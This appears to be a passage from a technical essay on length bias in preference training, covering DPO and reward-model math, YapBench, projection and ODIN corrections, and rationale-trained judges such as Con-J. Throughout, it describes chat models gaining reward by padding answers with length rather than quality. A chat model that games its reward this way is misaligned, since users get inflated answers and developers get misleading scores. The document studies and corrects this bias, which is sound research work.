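P(A over B) = σ(q + β·d)

Here q is the quality of answer A minus that of answer B, and d is A's length minus B's, in hundreds of words. This is the earlier regression for measuring length bias, without the position term and with quality scaled so that its coefficient is 1.

If β is 0.5, 200 words of padding add 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the sum, which offsets a quality deficit of 1. An answer with that deficit would win 27% of its comparisons at equal length, 50% with 200 words of padding, and 73% with 400.

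The padded ice answer is 80 words longer than the short one. If the two are equally good, the padded one wins with probability σ(0.4), or about 60%. A reward model that fits such labels well has to score the padded answer 0.4 higher.

The developer then trains a chat model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the model. If W is the score and τ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

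π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(W(x, y)/τ)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y to question x, and π_ref is the reference model's probability. A common value of τ is 0.1. A score advantage of 0.4 then multiplies the odds of the padded answer by e⁴, or about 55. A model that used to write the two ice answers equally often would now write the padded one 98% of the time, although the labels favoured it only 60 to 40. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so the change will be smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

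Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the labels with the chat model's own probabilities:

P(A over B) = σ(τ · [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))])

To match a 60% win rate with τ = 0.1, the difference in square brackets has to be about 4, which again multiplies the odds by about 55.

### How much longer do answers get?

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the reward that models gained in this kind of training. A reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement. The TÜLU 2 models that Hu and colleagues tested fit the same pattern, since their answers also grew longer under DPO.

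Other results fit it less well. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with DPO on 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets. In UltraFeedback, the preferred answers averaged 1,305 characters and the rejected ones 1,124. In Orca, the preferred answers were shorter, averaging 784 characters against 978. After training, the model's answers to test questions averaged about 2,000 characters on both datasets, which for Orca is about two and a half times the length of the preferred answers.

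DPO can do this because its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers compare. A model can learn to favour the preferred answer and still shift probability towards long texts that match neither answer. But the comparison doesn't include the length of the model's answers before preference training, so they may already have been long. On AlpacaEval, the same team found that DPO on Orca made answers slightly shorter, from 1,676 to 1,632 characters for one model and from 1,899 to 1,759 for another. A length preference in the labels therefore poorly predicts how long a trained model's answers will be, so developers need to measure the answers themselves.

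Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured answer length in finished chat models. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. For the question of which planet is the largest in the solar system, the reference answer is just "Jupiter". Each response scores

excess length = max(0, L − B)

where L is its length in characters and B is the length of the reference answer. The benchmark takes the median for each of three kinds of prompt (vague or meaningless input, short factual questions and one-line coding tasks) and averages the three medians.

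GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest average of the 76 models, at 22.7 extra characters. GPT-5.2 came ninth, with 86.8. It added 190 characters to answers to vague prompts but only 21 to answers to coding tasks, so one average can hide large differences between kinds of request.

Borisov and colleagues also report a mild upward trend by release date, with a correlation of 0.21 across 57 models. If those models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.45, so there may be no trend. Even if the correlation is accurate, release date would explain only about 4% of the variation between models. YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, though its questions are easy. It also cannot show whether preference labels caused the extra length.

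### Putting length into the loss

One correction accounts for length during training, so that the model does not have to explain the labels through its own preferences. Just and colleagues mention a version of DPO with such a term, from Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024). If the developer subtracts a cost λ from the reward for every word, the preference rule becomes

P(A over B) = σ(τ · [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))] + λ · (|A| − |B|))

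where |A| and |B| are the lengths of the answers in words.

With λ = 0.005 per word, the 80 extra words in the padded ice answer contribute 0.4, which is enough to explain its 60% win rate. The difference in square brackets can therefore stay at zero, and the model learns no preference for padding.

With λ = 0.01, however, the length term contributes 0.8, so the rest of the sum has to be −0.4 to fit the same labels. With τ = 0.1, the model then favours the short answer by about 55 to 1. This overcorrection does no harm in this pair, but it also affects answers whose extra words are useful. Suppose the ice answer about hydrogen bonds is better than the short one by 1 and also 80 words longer, so that it wins 80% of the time. The model learns the full advantage of 1 at λ = 0.005, but only 0.6 at λ = 0.01.

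The right λ is hard to find because the developer does not observe q. An estimate from ordinary pairs tends to be too high because it includes the credit that longer responses earn for the information they add. Expansion pairs give a better estimate, although padding written by one language model may not resemble the padding that a chat model produces during training.

### Reward models that penalise length

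Four of the five reward models in *One Bias After Another* were less accurate when the correct solution was the longer one. The paper had Llama 3.1-8B attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with each version of the correct one.

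The oldest of the five, a DeBERTa model from 2023, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, so nearly all of its success on the verbose solutions came from their length. AllenAI's much newer model had the largest bias in the other direction.

The study's explanation is that the developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove a preference for verbosity and went too far. This is plausible, and the study cites a paper by Bu and colleagues that found length corrections often overshoot. But the study did not train the same model with and without the curated data, and the newer models also differ from the DeBERTa model in size and architecture. The expanded solutions may also contain repetition or mistakes that a good reward model should penalise.

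The newer models do not penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with many kinds of question, their scores correlated positively with answer length (0.27 to 0.47), perhaps because longer answers there are better. "Overcorrected" describes only their behaviour on padded mathematics, and a developer who responded by adding a general bonus for length could make them worse on other tasks.

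### Removing the length direction

The study also tried to remove the bias without retraining. A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and computes the score from that list. The method first averages the hidden states of the verbose correct solutions and those of the concise ones, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that separates verbose solutions from concise ones. For any new text with hidden state h, it then computes

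h′ = h − (p·h)p

and scores h′ instead of h.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and p is (1, 0). A padded answer has the hidden state (3, 2), a short one has (1, 2), and the score is half the first number plus the second. The padded answer scores 3.5 and the short one 2.5. The projection changes both hidden states to (0, 2), so both answers then score 2.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise, before → after | Correct solution verbose, before → after | Gap before → after, in points |
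|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | −7.5 → −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | −25.0 → −6.4 |

The projection nearly closed the gap for the DeBERTa model and shrank it to three to six points for the others. It also left the DeBERTa model slightly below chance on both versions. Removing a bias does not make a reward model able to judge if it never could. Someone who looked only at the verbose solutions would wrongly think the correction had ruined a good model.

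The direction p contains whatever separates the two sets of solutions, which may include repetition and the style of Llama's rewrites as well as length. One direction may also miss part of the difference. After removing one direction, the researchers trained a classifier to tell verbose from concise solutions. It did no better than guessing on AllenAI's hidden states. On those of the smallest Skywork model, it ranked a verbose solution above a concise one 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

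Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points. The paper calls the average result non-inferior, but its margin was five points, and a drop that large would be a serious loss in many pipelines.

### Length within a question and across questions

In training, a reward model mostly compares answers to the same question. *One Bias After Another* tested something close to this with best-of-64 selection, in which a small model writes 64 answers to a question and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The paper compared its projection with a calibration method from Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) that models how reward varies with length and corrects the scores for it.

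On AlpacaEval questions, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all questions were pooled, as its developers intended. Within each question, however, its average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and in four of the five models longer answers now tended to score lower. The projection reduced the within-question correlation to 0.04.

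The correlation between length and score across all questions can differ from the correlation within a single question. A request for an essay may get longer answers and higher scores than a request for a date, even if length makes no difference to the scores within either request. A correction that removes the overall trend will then penalise the longer of two essays for no reason. Anyone who checks a reward model before training should therefore compute the correlation separately for each question and average the results.

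The projection improved the selected answers only slightly on average. On AlpacaEval, answers selected with the projection won an average of 51.1% of length-controlled comparisons, where 50% means no improvement, but those selected with AllenAI's model won only 46.2%. On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four changed by at most 0.2 points. The study did not train a chat model with the corrected rewards, so it does not show whether the projection would prevent such a model from learning to pad its answers.

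### Two scores, or better pairs

A reward model can also learn length and quality as separate outputs. In ODIN, a method from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), the score during training is the sum of two parts:

W = W_quality + W_length

The training encourages W_length to correlate with length and W_quality not to, while their sum has to fit the labels. The developer then discards W_length and trains the chat model on W_quality alone, so nobody has to choose a penalty per word. But if good answers in the data really are longer, W_length may include some of what makes them good, and the developer will discard that too.

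Counterfactual pairs can target padding more precisely. The developer adds expansion pairs with a soft label of 0.5, which trains the reward model to score both versions equally, and truncation pairs in which the complete answer is preferred. The truncation pairs help guard against overcorrection, because a reward model that penalised every extra word would get them wrong. In the fine-tuning experiment in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, disagreement with people about length fell by only 3.4 points, which suggests that a modest number of such pairs may not be enough.

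Testing for other biases afterwards makes sense whichever method a developer uses. *One Bias After Another* cites further work by some of the same researchers suggesting that correcting for one feature tends to shift the bias to another. For instance, a chat model that is no longer rewarded for extra sentences might use more lists and bold type instead.

### Learning to write the reasons

A rationale could keep a model from crediting length when the judge was really responding to accuracy. Just and colleagues asked a language model to explain the preferred choice in each pair and added a term to the DPO loss:

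loss = −log P(A over B) − γ · log π(r | x, A over B)

The first term is ordinary DPO, for a pair in which A won. The second term trains the chat model to write the rationale, r, when given the question, both answers and the label. The weight on this term, γ, was 2 in the main experiments. The finished model answers questions as usual, without writing a rationale.

On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to train a model that beat the model before preference training in 60% of comparisons. With rationales, about 3,000 pairs were enough. The models trained with rationales also won more than 60% of direct comparisons with the DPO models and gave shorter answers to test questions.

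| Training data | Average answer length, DPO | Average answer length, DPO with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | 2,021 | 364 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,066 | 1,299 |

Just and colleagues conclude that rationales reduce verbosity bias. The win rates are weak evidence for this because they prompted the judge, GPT-4o, to pick the answer that was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", which gave an advantage to models that wrote shorter answers.

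The answers may also be shorter because many of the rationales are only a few sentences long. Training a model to write thousands of short texts might shorten everything it writes, whatever those texts say. The effect almost disappeared on AlpacaEval, where answers from models trained on Orca with and without rationales differed by fewer than ten characters on average.

The content of the rationales matters for quality. When Just and colleagues shuffled the rationales so that each one accompanied the wrong pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the original rationales. When they reversed the meaning of each rationale, the model won 10%. They did not report the length of these models' answers, which would have shown whether the content also caused the shortening. If the model trained on shuffled rationales also wrote short answers, the content could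 not be the cause.

### Judges that learn from their own rationales

Developers can also use rationales to train the judge. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025; not the team behind *Justice or Prejudice?*) built a judge called Con-J from Qwen2-7B, a small open model. The model wrote eight judgments of each pair of answers, each with a rationale followed by a verdict, and the researchers sorted them by whether the verdict matched the human label. Sometimes all eight verdicts agreed, which left no contrast to train on, so the researchers also told the model which answer was better, once correctly and once incorrectly, and asked for a judgment to match. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the judgments with correct verdicts.

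Con-J agreed with the human labels on 72.4% of creative writing pairs, compared with 69.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. The figures were 85.0% and 84.8% in mathematics, and 70.1% and 69.4% in coding. A version of Con-J that gave only verdicts was about as accurate as the full one, so the rationales did little to improve accuracy on ordinary data.

The rationales made more difference when the training data was misleading. The researchers used pairs of answers to mathematics problems, with the correct answer labelled as preferred and the other one wrong. In a chosen share of the training pairs, they had GPT-4o rephrase the correct answer without adding information, then appended the rephrased text to the original. A judge could then fit the labels either by learning mathematics or by learning to prefer longer answers.

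After training on pairs that all had this padding, Con-J chose correctly in 58.7% of the ordinary test pairs in which the correct answer was the shorter one, and the version without rationales did so in 47.1%. Both versions had similar accuracy over the whole test set, so the version without rationales must have done better than Con-J when the correct answer was longer, as one would expect if it relied more on length.

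The rationales helped, but 58.7% is still close to chance. Part of the benefit may come from what the model had learned before this training. In a related test with formatting instead of length, the untrained model correctly judged 85.6% of the items on which Con-J outperformed the reward model, but only 49.8% of the items on which Con-J did worse. Mathematics probably suits this method because a rationale can identify an error in the calculation.

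A larger limitation is that the labels in this experiment always favoured the better answer, even though the padding made length a misleading clue. A judge with a length bias sometimes labels a longer, worse answer as the better one. If the developer then tells a model which answer "won" and asks it to write a judgment that agrees, the model has to defend the wrong answer, and the easiest defence may be that this answer is more thorough. Training could then reinforce the length bias that Con-J resisted in this test.

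Without a limit, the judge also wrote longer and longer judgments as training went on, so Ye and colleagues capped them at 512 tokens and treated any that were cut off as wrong. A developer who trains a judge this way should track the length of its rationales as well as the length of the answers it prefers.

Con-J's rationales became more accurate with training, but GPT-4o's ratings suggest that they also matched Con-J's verdicts somewhat less well. When GPT-4o found that a rationale did not fully support its verdict, the verdict was right only 59.9% of the time, so these are good cases for a person to check in an audit.

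### When the rationale gives away the label

Just and colleagues train the model to write the rationales they collected. A developer might instead give the rationale to a reward model as an input, alongside the question and the answers, in the hope that it will learn to judge better. But most rationales reveal which answer won. The reward model can pick the winner from a sentence such as "Answer 2 contains a calculation error" without using the answers.

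Suppose a reward model matches 75% of the labels from the answers alone, and the rationale makes the winner obvious in 95% of pairs. A model that learns only to read the rationale can match about 95% of the labels. It loses that advantage when it scores new answers without a rationale, and it may do worse than 75% because it never had to compare the answers. The high accuracy also hides any length bias, since the model reproduces biased labels as easily as fair ones.

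Just and colleagues' theory of their method illustrates the problem. They show that training with rationales needs fewer examples under two conditions. The rationale must determine the label almost completely, with little irrelevant content, and the trained model must learn little from the question and its two answers beyond what the label and rationale already contain. A model that ignores the answers and infers the label from the rationale would meet both conditions very well. The proof does not explain their experimental results, because it concerns a model that is given the rationale when it predicts the label, whereas the experiments train a model that answers questions without one.

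Ye and colleagues gave the untrained judge rationales from Con-J as inputs, and its verdicts became more accurate. The rationales may have given it useful information about the answers, but it could have improved just as much by copying Con-J's conclusions.

A simple check is to train a second model on the rationales without the question or answers. If it predicts the labels nearly as well as the full model, the rationales reveal the labels. Another check is to give the full model a rationale that supports the losing answer. If its verdict usually switches, it is relying on the rationale rather than comparing the answers.

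Deleting phrases like "Answer 1 is better" from a rationale does not hide the verdict, because the praise and criticism also reveal the winner. Rationales written in a separate call are especially unsuitable as inputs, since the judge wrote each one to defend a stored verdict. They are safer as training targets, though a model can still learn the wrong thing from them.

### Could rationales teach the bias again?

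Suppose the judge preferred the padded ice answer and gave the rationale that it "explains the point more thoroughly". A developer might correct the label, or add a length term to the loss, but still train on that rationale. This would train the model to describe padding as a merit, and it could also affect the model's answers, since the same weights produce both.

An example from Just and colleagues shows that such descriptions can be unreliable. The question is about the organs that secrete hormones to keep the body in balance. According to a short, general rationale, the preferred answer identifies the kidneys directly, while the other "goes into excessive detail". According to a longer rationale for the same choice, the preferred answer is better because it is detailed, and the other does not name the hormones. At least one of these rationales must misdescribe the answers. A model trained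 on the first might learn to be brief, while one trained on the second might learn to elaborate, although the label is the same.

Just and colleagues observed that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. Neither they nor Ye and colleagues tested whether rationales that praise detail make answers longer or make a judge more favourable to padding, so this risk is plausible but has no direct evidence.

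A developer could test this fairly cheaply by keeping the pairs and labels fixed and writing two sets of rationales of equal length, one that credits the winner's thoroughness wherever possible and one that mentions only accuracy and relevance. A third set, with the rationales shuffled between pairs, would show how much of any change comes from training on extra text. The developer would then train one model on each set and compare the lengths of the models' answers to new questions. For judges, the developer would compare bias scores b on expansion pairs and accuracy on truncation pairs. Until someone runs this experiment, it is sensible to search the rationales for praise of length or detail before training, and to check by hand whether the winning answer contains more information.
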